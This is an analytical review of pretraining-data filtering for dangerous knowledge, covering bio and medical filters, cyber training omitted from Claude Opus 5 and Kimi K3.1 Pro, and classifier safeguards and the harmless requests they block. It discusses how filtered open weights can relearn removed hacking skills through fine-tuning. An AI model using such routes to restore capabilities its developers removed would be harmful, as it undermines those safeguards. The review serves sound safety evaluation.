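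O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that serves legitimate science but could also help someone make a weapon. The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. A small language model trained as a classifier could then review the flagged documents. In the mid-training data, the list alone flagged 9.4% of documents. The classifier reduced this to 5.0% at a very strict threshold of 0.0105, and to 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5.

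On labelled test documents, the list had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44% to 58%. Precision is probably much lower on ordinary web text, where the target subject is rarer. Suppose 1% of a million documents cover the subject, and a filter catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would remove 9,800 documents on the subject and 49,500 harmless ones, a precision of about 17%.

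A filter can also work on single tokens rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from a corpus of educational web pages and compared the two approaches. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text, and still left medical passages in the remaining documents.

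The study filtered medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it, but this leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents, because the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool.

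The harmful-knowledge test consisted of multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and only the points above that can reflect knowledge. Filtering reduced those points from 8.7 to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction Anthropic reports. Relative to the raw score, the reduction is 9%.

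The filtered model predicted prose and computer code about as well as the unfiltered one, and it showed no significant drop on MMLU overall or on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. The effect on mathematics was noisier, as filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others. Filtering too aggressively reduced performance most in the natural sciences.

They chose the reported threshold after seeing these trade-offs, which could make the result look slightly better than it would in a fresh run. The models also knew little to begin with, which is a larger concern. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above the scores of both Anthropic models. Removing a third of a small amount of knowledge with no measurable loss of general ability doesn't establish that a developer could do the same with a model that knows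 a lot.

The study also found that a classifier can do well on its own tests and still filter pretraining data poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the best of the classifiers at separating harmful from harmless synthetic documents. But when Chen, Tucker and colleagues used it to double-check a smaller classifier's decisions on real pretraining data, the combined filter slightly raised the pretrained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it.

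### Dual-use biology in a larger experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They replaced the removed text, partly by repeating some of what remained, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

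The table gives scores in per cent for every combination of filters the researchers tried. "List" means that they removed every document the word list flagged, and "list + classifier" means that they kept the flagged documents the classifier cleared. The two dual-use columns use different forms of WMDP's biology questions. In the first, the prompt includes the four options. In the second, it contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on both.

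| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Dual-use, options shown | Dual-use, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | Lambada | HellaSwag | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| List | List | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| List | List + classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| List + classifier | List + classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
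| List + classifier | List | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

All four filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden, but filtering removed half of the best one's above-chance score when the options were shown. This difference probably reflects guessing more than knowledge. The researchers had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models still scored 49% to 57% on those questions, so including them would have made filtering look less effective than it was.

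Three of the four filtered models had a higher general average than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of the largest gain comes from Lambada, which tests predicting a missing word. Lambada scores varied by almost 7 points among the filtered models, and there is no obvious reason for removing virology to raise them. Without Lambada, the best filtered model's average is within 0.2 points of the unfiltered model's.

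MMLU scores were slightly lower when the researchers filtered the mid-training data with the list alone. Both models trained that way scored 43.2, while the two whose mid-training data was also filtered with the classifier scored 43.9 and 44.8. How strictly the researchers filtered the much larger pretraining corpus made no consistent difference. A plausible explanation is that the mid-training data had a far higher share of academic papers, so a crude filter removed more useful science there. In at least one of the two better models, the researchers also replaced the removed mid-training documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept up the amount of harmless science. With only one model for each combination, a difference of a point or so could still be chance.

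In a post on *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the work, says the researchers were surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little harm. They came to think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. Glarou and Jaggi found in *DETER* (2026) that a filtered model can relearn part of the missing knowledge when trained on enough text about the subject.

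### Medicine as a stand-in

Small models can't do anything dangerous enough to measure, so Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the pretraining data instead of dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss (the error in predicting text) on medical articles, biology articles, and papers on other subjects.

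At the largest size, the filtered models scored around chance on two multiple-choice medical exams, while the unfiltered one did substantially better. Ordinary pretraining evidently teaches a lot of medicine, which helps explain why the first medical models gained so little from further medical training.

The gap was clearer in written answers. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering reduced the correctness of medical answers by a factor of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both figures), and document filtering reduced it less.

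### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The paper's main measure is compute slowdown, where compute is the total number of calculations used in training. The slowdown is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, it was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

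This is easy to misread as the extra compute a filtered model would need to catch up with an unfiltered one. That figure would be larger, because the filtered models also improved more slowly in medicine as they grew. Suppose that the medical loss of unfiltered models falls with compute as a·C^(−α), and that of filtered models as b·C^(−β), where β is smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

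slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α).

The exponent of C is positive, so the slowdown grows with scale. If β were four-fifths of α, for example, a 900-fold increase in compute would roughly quadruple the slowdown. To catch up, a model trained on the filtered data would need its compute multiplied by the slowdown raised to the power α/β, which is more than the slowdown. Rathi and Radford don't estimate that figure, and doing so would require assuming that the trends continue far beyond the models they trained.

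The 7,000-fold figure already seems to involve some extrapolation. The researchers followed the usual recipe for efficient training, in which compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so their largest model would have used about 900 times as much compute as their smallest. An unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series, so they must have extended the unfiltered trend below the smallest model they trained. The 30-fold figure for document filtering lies well within the range they trained. Token removal was clearly much more effective than document filtering, but the 7,000 is better read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

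The slowdown also measures how well the model predicts medical text, which isn't the same as skill at medicine. Filtering directly changes what the model learns to predict, so this measure probably makes filtering look more effective than it is, and the exam results are the fairer test.

### The harm to biology and to ordinary requests

Token filtering slightly lowered the 1.8-billion-parameter models' scores on biology questions but had no visible effect on other science or on non-scientific subjects. To test the effect of the filtering threshold, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

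Stricter thresholds raised the loss on non-medical text as well as on medical text. Among models trained on heavily filtered data, the larger ones had a better combination of poor medical prediction and good prediction of other text. This is probably because a strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest, and a larger model can learn more from what is left. The trend covers models of up to 521 million parameters, so it is only modest evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

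Filtering also affected how well the chat models could be fine-tuned to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge would not detect these unnecessary refusals. All the filtered models gave very slightly worse written answers to ordinary requests, but that comparison comes from a single run.

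### Whether a filter can be precise

Medicine is a convenient stand-in partly because the researchers could choose which subjects it included. They counted virology, immunology and medical genetics as medicine, so they treated the loss of those subjects as a success. A developer who wants a model to help with vaccines but not with weapons can't do that. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and useful knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so filtering by keyword or removing whole topics can't separate them. It proposes leaving the dangerous sentences in the training text and putting a marker in front of each one.

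The word list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", and any two of these are enough to flag a document. A filter that relied on the list alone would discard a great deal of ordinary immunology. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their filters removed a lot of data and may have affected the models in ways that standard benchmarks don't show. They regard better classification as a solvable engineering problem, and the results for token filtering partly support this.

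Better classifiers can only help if the two kinds of knowledge are separable in the text. School and college biology seems roughly separable from dual-use knowledge, since the models lost most of the latter and little else. Research-level biology is harder to separate, because the same paper on how a virus infects cells may serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. None of these experiments tested whether a filtered model could still help a working virologist, and models that scored about 45% on MMLU would have been of little use to one even without filtering.

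*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering out entire domains of science or engineering builds more durable safeguards than filtering out niche topics. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and lists high costs, classification errors and reduced dataset quality among its drawbacks. If filters must be broad to work well, they work best where they also remove the largest amount of harmless knowledge. The first paper leaves open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity, the field that developers left out of training for some recently released frontier models.

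Filtering is also better suited to removing facts than to changing attitudes. When Maini and colleagues pretrained a model only on text with the lowest harm score, it complied with harmful requests slightly more often than a model trained on the original web text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which a filter can find, whereas willingness to comply does not depend on particular facts.

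The effect of filtering on more capable models is less clear. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* warns that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve. This is compatible with the finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale, because the slowdown is measured relative to unfiltered models. A larger filtered model falls further behind them while still getting better at medicine in absolute terms. Whether a model can help with a weapon at all depends on its absolute ability, and a very capable model might work out the missing facts from general chemistry and biology or look them up. The developer would then have to remove more of those subjects too, and the loss of general ability would be much larger than in any of these experiments.

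### Filtering for quality

Nearly all developers already filter their pretraining data to remove spam, repetition and badly written pages. This quality filtering is meant to make the model better at everything, so it has failed if general scores fall. A subject filter is meant to prevent the model from learning about a particular subject, and it may remove excellent text to do so. Evidence about how one kind of filter affects general ability therefore doesn't carry over directly to the other.

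Quality filtering usually helps at ordinary compute budgets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same web data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested whether filtering still helps with far more compute. They compared training on full samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with training on versions filtered in five ways, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text.

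On the smallest sample, about 670 million tokens, the unfiltered data did worst at low training budgets and best at high ones. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted good text better when trained on the unfiltered data than on any filtered version. With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered data looked unlikely ever to catch up with four of the five filtered versions. On larger samples, the unfiltered data needed more passes to beat a standard filter. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass over the smallest sample, three over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion.

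When the researchers added documents with their words in random order to the pretraining data, the larger models improved, presumably because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Small models got worse. The proposed explanation is that a large enough network can handle bad text in separate components, while in a small network it interferes with everything else. Well-written but false text should still harm models of any size.

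Mohri and colleagues project that, for the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered data would start to beat the standard filter at around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. The projection extends results from samples of at most 10 billion tokens and covers only pretraining, not mid-training or fine-tuning. They expect quality filtering to remain important where compute is limited, as it currently is for every developer.

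The result bears indirectly on subject filters. If a large model can learn something even from scrambled pages, the text a filter discards has some value, and that value matters more when a developer is short of data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues drew on a larger pool to replace the text they removed. A developer who already trains on every usable page has no such pool and would have to repeat old text or accept a smaller corpus. Large models might also learn more than small ones from the fragments a leaky filter misses, which could make the filter less effective.

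## Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: cybersecurity left out of training

The data-filtering experiments used small models and subjects such as medicine and biology. Cybersecurity is harder to separate from a model's other work, because attacking software and repairing it both start with looking for mistakes in the code. In 2026, two developers nevertheless held back cybersecurity training from large models that they wanted to excel at programming. Both models still programmed well and remained very capable at hacking. Neither developer appears to have published general scores for the same model with and without that training, so the evidence on any loss of general ability is indirect.

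### A first attempt with Opus 4.7

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in spring 2026, because attackers might misuse its skill at finding software flaws. Anthropic's next general release was Claude Opus 4.7, on 16 April. Bathgate reports in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that Anthropic tried to lower this model's cyber ability in particular during training. Bathgate could not remember another developer doing this to a frontier model.

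Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering and weaker than Mythos at cyber tasks. Neither result measures the effect of trying to reduce its cyber ability, since the models differ in other ways and the statement that Bathgate quotes gives no method or scores. The gain in software engineering shows only that any harm to programming was smaller than the gains from other changes. Anthropic also released the model with filters that block risky requests, so it did not rely on reduced cyber ability alone.

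### Opus 5 on general tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, says that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill it has in them probably comes from general improvement. This is a much weaker restriction than data filtering. The card's description of the training data mentions filtering in general but not the removal of security text, so Opus 5 was presumably trained on a great deal of security text and lacked only targeted practice on security tasks.

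Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, a more expensive and more capable model from June 2026. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which Opus 5 replaced. The BenchCAD score measures how much the shape a model produces overlaps with the correct one.

| Test | What it tests | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD, with tools | rebuilding a 3D part from pictures | 52.1 | 82.1 | 67.8 |
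| GDP.pdf, without tools | analysing professional documents | 77.5 | 83.4 | 81.8 |
| ProgramBench, fifth round | rebuilding a program from its behaviour | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| Chartography, without tools | reading specialised charts | 17.0 | 29.6 | 36.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | healthcare | 57.4 | 59.8 | 66.0 |

Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on the first two tests and matched it on the third, but these leads depend on the test conditions. Mythos 5 led on BenchCAD without tools, by 37.8 to 36.6, and on GDP.pdf with tools, by 87.3 to 85.5.

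A model can evidently match a top model on some kinds of general work without targeted cyber training. Opus 5 might still have scored higher with that training, because exploiting a security flaw takes long, careful work with code, and practice at it could plausibly help with other programming.

### The cyber ability that general training supplied

Opus 5 learned a lot about hacking anyway. Anthropic ran four tests of this ability with its safeguards off. OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, covers 228 open-source projects and scores both whether a model finds a flaw and how far it gets in exploiting it. The Firefox 147 test uses known flaws in an old version of the browser and counts working exploits over 250 trials. ExploitBench measures progress towards a working exploit, and CyScenarioBench covers operations with many stages that depend on one another.

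| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a flaw found (%) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80 |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success (%) | 68.8 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits (%) | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed (%) | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 |

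Opus 5 closed almost the whole gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 at finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz, but just over half the gap at exploiting flaws in Firefox. One plausible reason is that finding flaws resembles ordinary debugging, which any good programming model practises constantly, while few programmers ever need to write an exploit.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a smaller difference. It had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated computer networks and judged it similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed the easiest network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-protected network, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. At that time, only Mythos Preview had finished the third network, which simulates an industrial control system.

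These networks contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Success on them may therefore depend more on patience and planning than on writing difficult exploits, which would explain why Opus 5 did so well. But Mythos 5 had a clear lead on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long operations, although Anthropic used only nine of its challenges. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so results on them are weak evidence about attacks on well-defended organisations.

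### Why the gap doesn't measure the omission

The 36-point gap in Firefox exploits may not come entirely from leaving out cyber training. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, and the card's cyber chapter doesn't explain how Anthropic trained Mythos 5 for such tasks. Opus 5 also trailed on charts and healthcare, where cyber training should hardly matter, so part of the exploit gap may reflect a less capable model. The exploit gap is much wider than the other two, which hints at a cause specific to cyber tasks, but the evidence is weak because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another.

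The next Opus model weakens it further. Opus 5.5 was released two months after Opus 5, and according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it equals or beats the newer Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also reports that it matches Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use, on most work. Cyber ability and general ability therefore rose together.

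It is less clear whether Anthropic also left cyber tasks out of the training for Opus 5.5. The executive summary of the Opus 5 card states that the model had no specific cyber training, but the cyber paragraph in the Opus 5.5 summary does not. If Anthropic left them out again, general training was enough to reach the level of its strongest cyber model within two months. Otherwise, some of the gain may come from cyber training. Comparing Opus 5 with an otherwise identical version trained on cyber tasks would have shown how much the omission affected both hacking and general work.

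### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, came closer to that experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as the company scaled up this later training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks used in RL. It removed both from the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

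Moonshot then tested versions of the model trained with and without the security data on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained with the data exploited 90.5% of the flaws within three attempts, and the released version, trained without it, exploited 81.0%. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but most of the ability remained. Kimi K3 had scored only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new model gained 57 points over K3 with the security data and 48 without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement came from other training.

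Allowing three attempts may hide some of the loss. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solved 90.5% within three attempts would solve about 54% on the first, and one that solved 81.0% would solve about 43%. The gap would be about 12 points on a single attempt, instead of 9.5. This is only an illustration, because real tasks vary in difficulty. But an attacker who gets one chance might notice the removal more than the published scores indicate.

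The test also seems to be very small. Moonshot reports 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek, and all four published scores fit a test with 21 tasks (7, 17, 18 and 19 solved). A larger test could give the same percentages, but this would be quite a coincidence unless its size were a multiple of 21. With 21 tasks, the removal accounts for two extra failures. If two equally able models differ on exactly two tasks, one or the other will win both half the time, so chance could easily explain the result. The rise from K3's 7 tasks to 17 is much harder to attribute to chance.

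Maier points out that nobody outside Moonshot can check these figures, because the company has not published the test. He adds that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. He still considers the comparison valuable and suggests asking other developers for the same one. Even a small experiment of this kind is better evidence about the effect of omitting the data than a comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, since the two Kimi versions share a base model.

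### What Moonshot's general scores leave out

The general scores in the Kimi launch post are for the released model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. Moonshot says the model improved on K3 in every field.

Leaving cybersecurity out of training clearly didn't prevent K3.1 Pro from becoming a strong programmer. But it also had far more RL than K3, which could have outweighed a loss of several points. Measuring that loss would require the unfiltered version's scores on the same general tests, which are missing. Moonshot must have had that version, since it ran the exploit test on it, and running the general tests too would have taken little compute compared with training a new model.

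Any loss would most likely appear in neighbouring skills, as it did in biology when researchers filtered out medicine. For a programming model, these skills include writing secure code, fixing flaws and working close to the operating system. A general coding average could miss a loss there. Removing cybersecurity could also have helped slightly elsewhere if Moonshot used the freed training time for other coding tasks.

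### Outside tests of the published weights

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid publishing weights that extend the frontier of cyber ability. The company also argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model with no security skill would be useless for that, so a partial reduction suits both goals.

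AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro after Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks, the first time an open-weight model had reached that level. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed one network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. That difference is well within chance. It also reports that Kimi succeeded once on a harder version and Mythos 5 not at all, and that neither finished the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had.

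This broadly supports Moonshot's claim about the frontier, since Kimi matched a closed model from June but fell short of more recent ones. It also confirms that the released model is very capable in absolute terms. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or jailbreak it.

In July, the older Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a different simulated attack, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi evidently improved a great deal by October, even with the security data removed. AISI tested only the released version, so the outside tests can't show how much more Kimi would have improved with those data.

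Publishing the weights also makes the removal easier to undo. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model on security data, and Glarou and Jaggi found that a filtered model can relearn part of what it missed. K3.1 Pro probably has more security knowledge to build on than their model did, because it starts from K3 and Moonshot removed data from the later stages of training.

### Blocking requests after training

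A company that keeps its weights private can leave cyber ability in the model and block its use. Anthropic does this with classifiers, separate programs that monitor each conversation. In Opus 5, a first classifier reads the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Although Anthropic left cyber training out of Opus 5, it gave the model nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, because Opus 5's cyber ability sometimes came close to that of Mythos 5.

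Classifiers leave the model's weights unchanged, so they cause no forgetting, and Anthropic can relax them for approved security researchers. However, they also block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. For example, Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code, but the classifiers block it from looking for them in compiled programs. Attackers search compiled programs for flaws more often than defenders do, though Anthropic accepts that some of the blocked requests are innocent.

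Results on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks in science, engineering and programming, give an idea of how often classifiers intervene in ordinary work. Opus 5's classifiers intervened in 5% of calls to the model, affecting 4% of trials, while Fable 5's intervened in 42% of calls, affecting 26% of trials. The older Opus 4.8 took over the blocked calls for both models. The card doesn't separate cyber interventions from others, and some may have come from the biology safeguards, since the test includes computational biology.

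Opus 5 scored 44.4% on this test, Fable 5 33.7% and Opus 4.8 18.7%. If the trials affected by the interventions succeeded as often as Opus 4.8 does on average, Fable 5 must have succeeded in about 39% of the unaffected trials. If the affected trials would otherwise have gone as well as the rest, the classifiers lowered Fable 5's score by about 5 points. The same rough method gives about 1 point for Opus 5. The true figures could be higher or lower, because the affected tasks may not be typical and Opus 4.8 may have handled only part of each. Running Mythos 5 on the same tasks would give a better estimate, since it is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards.

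Under the assumptions above, interventions by Fable 5's classifiers account for about 4 points of Opus 5's 10.7-point lead over Fable 5 on FrontierBench. Those points are therefore not evidence that omitting cyber training helps general ability.

Over-refusal tests can miss this cost entirely. When Anthropic tested the models on harmless requests without the classifiers, Fable 5 refused 0.01% and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. By this measure Fable 5 was less restrictive, but its users would have run into far more interventions on FrontierBench. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions with Opus 5 than with Fable 5.

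Later models kept the classifiers, and Anthropic became more cautious because these models were more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a wider safety margin that still blocks some harmless uses. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept Opus 5's rules for Opus 5.5 but temporarily widened the safety margin while it worked to reduce false alarms. Restrictions also spread to cheaper models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* that Sonnet 5.5 was the first model in its line to have cyber safeguards. Martin adds that Anthropic announced a ban on code-breaking work with Claude in December. The ban applies to every customer, so it would also stop researchers who look for weaknesses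 in encryption in order to fix them.

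## Training only on licensed, permitted or dated text

Moonshot left out security data to weaken its model in that one area. Developers also exclude text because it is copyrighted, its owners object or it postdates a chosen year, and any loss of ability is then unintended. These exclusions can weaken a model by shrinking its training data or by removing whole subjects or styles of writing, such as conversation. So far, obeying website owners' objections has made little measurable difference to small models. Training only on openly licensed text has mostly reduced everyday common sense, and training only on text up to 1930 has reduced a model's abilities much more.

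### Pages whose owners opted out

Website owners can tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt, and far more owners have done this since mid-2023. Most collections of web text follow the rules that applied on the day of the crawl, so they still contain pages whose owners have since objected. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, including pages collected before the sites blocked crawlers. This removed 8% of the tokens.

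The data compliance gap is the difference in performance between a model trained on the full corpus and one trained only on the permitted part, with everything else the same. Measuring it is therefore an ablation, and the size of the gap can vary with the task, the model and the length of training.

Training only on permitted text made almost no difference to general knowledge. Fan's group trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Across ten tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the one trained on permitted text averaged 42.8%. The permitted-text model was ahead only because of Winogrande, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2% and guessing gives 50%. Without that test it was 0.3 points behind, which is also negligible. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well cut another 4% of the tokens and left the average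 at 42.6%.

The model trained only on permitted text did nearly as well as the full-corpus model, partly because other sites had republished the excluded articles. The share of documents containing a long passage from the *New York Times* fell only from 0.35% to 0.27%. The models were also too small to have learned much from the articles in the first place. On questions about *New York Times* articles, the full-corpus model scored 28.9% and the permitted-text model 27.5%, where guessing gives 25%. Fan and colleagues warn that larger models memorise more, so the gap could grow with size.

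The clearest sign of a loss was in medicine. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without blocked pages from nine medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central. Including the blocked pages raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of claims about health and science.

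This evidence is weaker than it seems. The PubMedQA gain is only eight questions out of 500. Adding blocked mathematics and science pages instead of medical ones also raised the score on the claims, to 45.6%. In a shorter run, the medical pages did not improve the PubMedQA score. Blocked news and science pages did not consistently improve scores in their own subjects, but they supplied only 1 to 1.4 billion tokens each, compared with about 10 billion from the medical sites.

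Even so, this study comes closest to isolating the effect of missing subjects. The models in each comparison were trained on the same number of tokens, and the filter barely changed the mix of formats, apart from leaving fewer news articles and more personal blogs.

### Only openly licensed text

An opt-out rule allows any page whose owner hasn't objected, while a licence rule excludes most of the web because it allows only text whose owner has given permission or whose copyright has ended. A licence rule can also allow text that an opt-out rule excludes. BioMed Central, for example, publishes its articles under open licences but blocks crawlers.

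Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They excluded text under non-commercial licences, and also text written by language models because its legal status is unsettled. Filtering reduced the collection to 1.8 terabytes. In the final training mix, one set of research papers supplied 27% of the tokens, and openly licensed web pages supplied less than 9%.

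They used this mix to train two Comma models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The table compares each with models of the same size and token count trained on unlicensed text, five for the first (including the original Llama) and three for the second (including Llama 2). On the two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works.

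| Test | Comma, 1 trillion | Five rivals | Comma, 2 trillion | Three rivals | Qwen3 8B, 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4 | 27.8–45.2 | 49.8 | 28.2–48.5 | 77.0 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 52.8 | 42.8–50.8 | 45.8 | 45.2–49.5 | 57.2 |
| HumanEval | 36.5 | 11.1–27.6 | 44.2 | 18.2–43.1 | 94.5 |
| MBPP | 35.5 | 15.9–33.9 | 41.5 | 27.5–43.8 | 67.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 62.6 | 70.3–77.6 | 64.4 | 73.4–76.2 | 77.0 |
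| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.8 | 76.0–78.0 | 72.5 | 76.7–77.9 | 78.2 |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 48.6–54.5 | 57.4 | 51.6–58.8 | 71.3 |

Comma did well at code and academic knowledge and was clearly worst at HellaSwag and PIQA. Kandpal and colleagues say the 1-trillion-token model won more than half the tests, but their count leaves out two of the five rival models. Against all five, it won five of the 11 tests.

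The 2-trillion-token Comma trailed Qwen3 8B, one of the best open models of its size in 2025, by 13.9 points on average. Qwen3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, but how much of the gap this explains depends on the test. On MMLU, Qwen3 led by 27 points, but Comma beat every rival trained with the same compute as it, so there is no sign that the licence rule contributed to the gap. More compute probably did, along with better data and methods. On HellaSwag, Qwen3 led by 12.6 points, and the rivals that used the same compute as Comma also led it by 9 to 12 points, so Comma's training text accounts for most of that gap.

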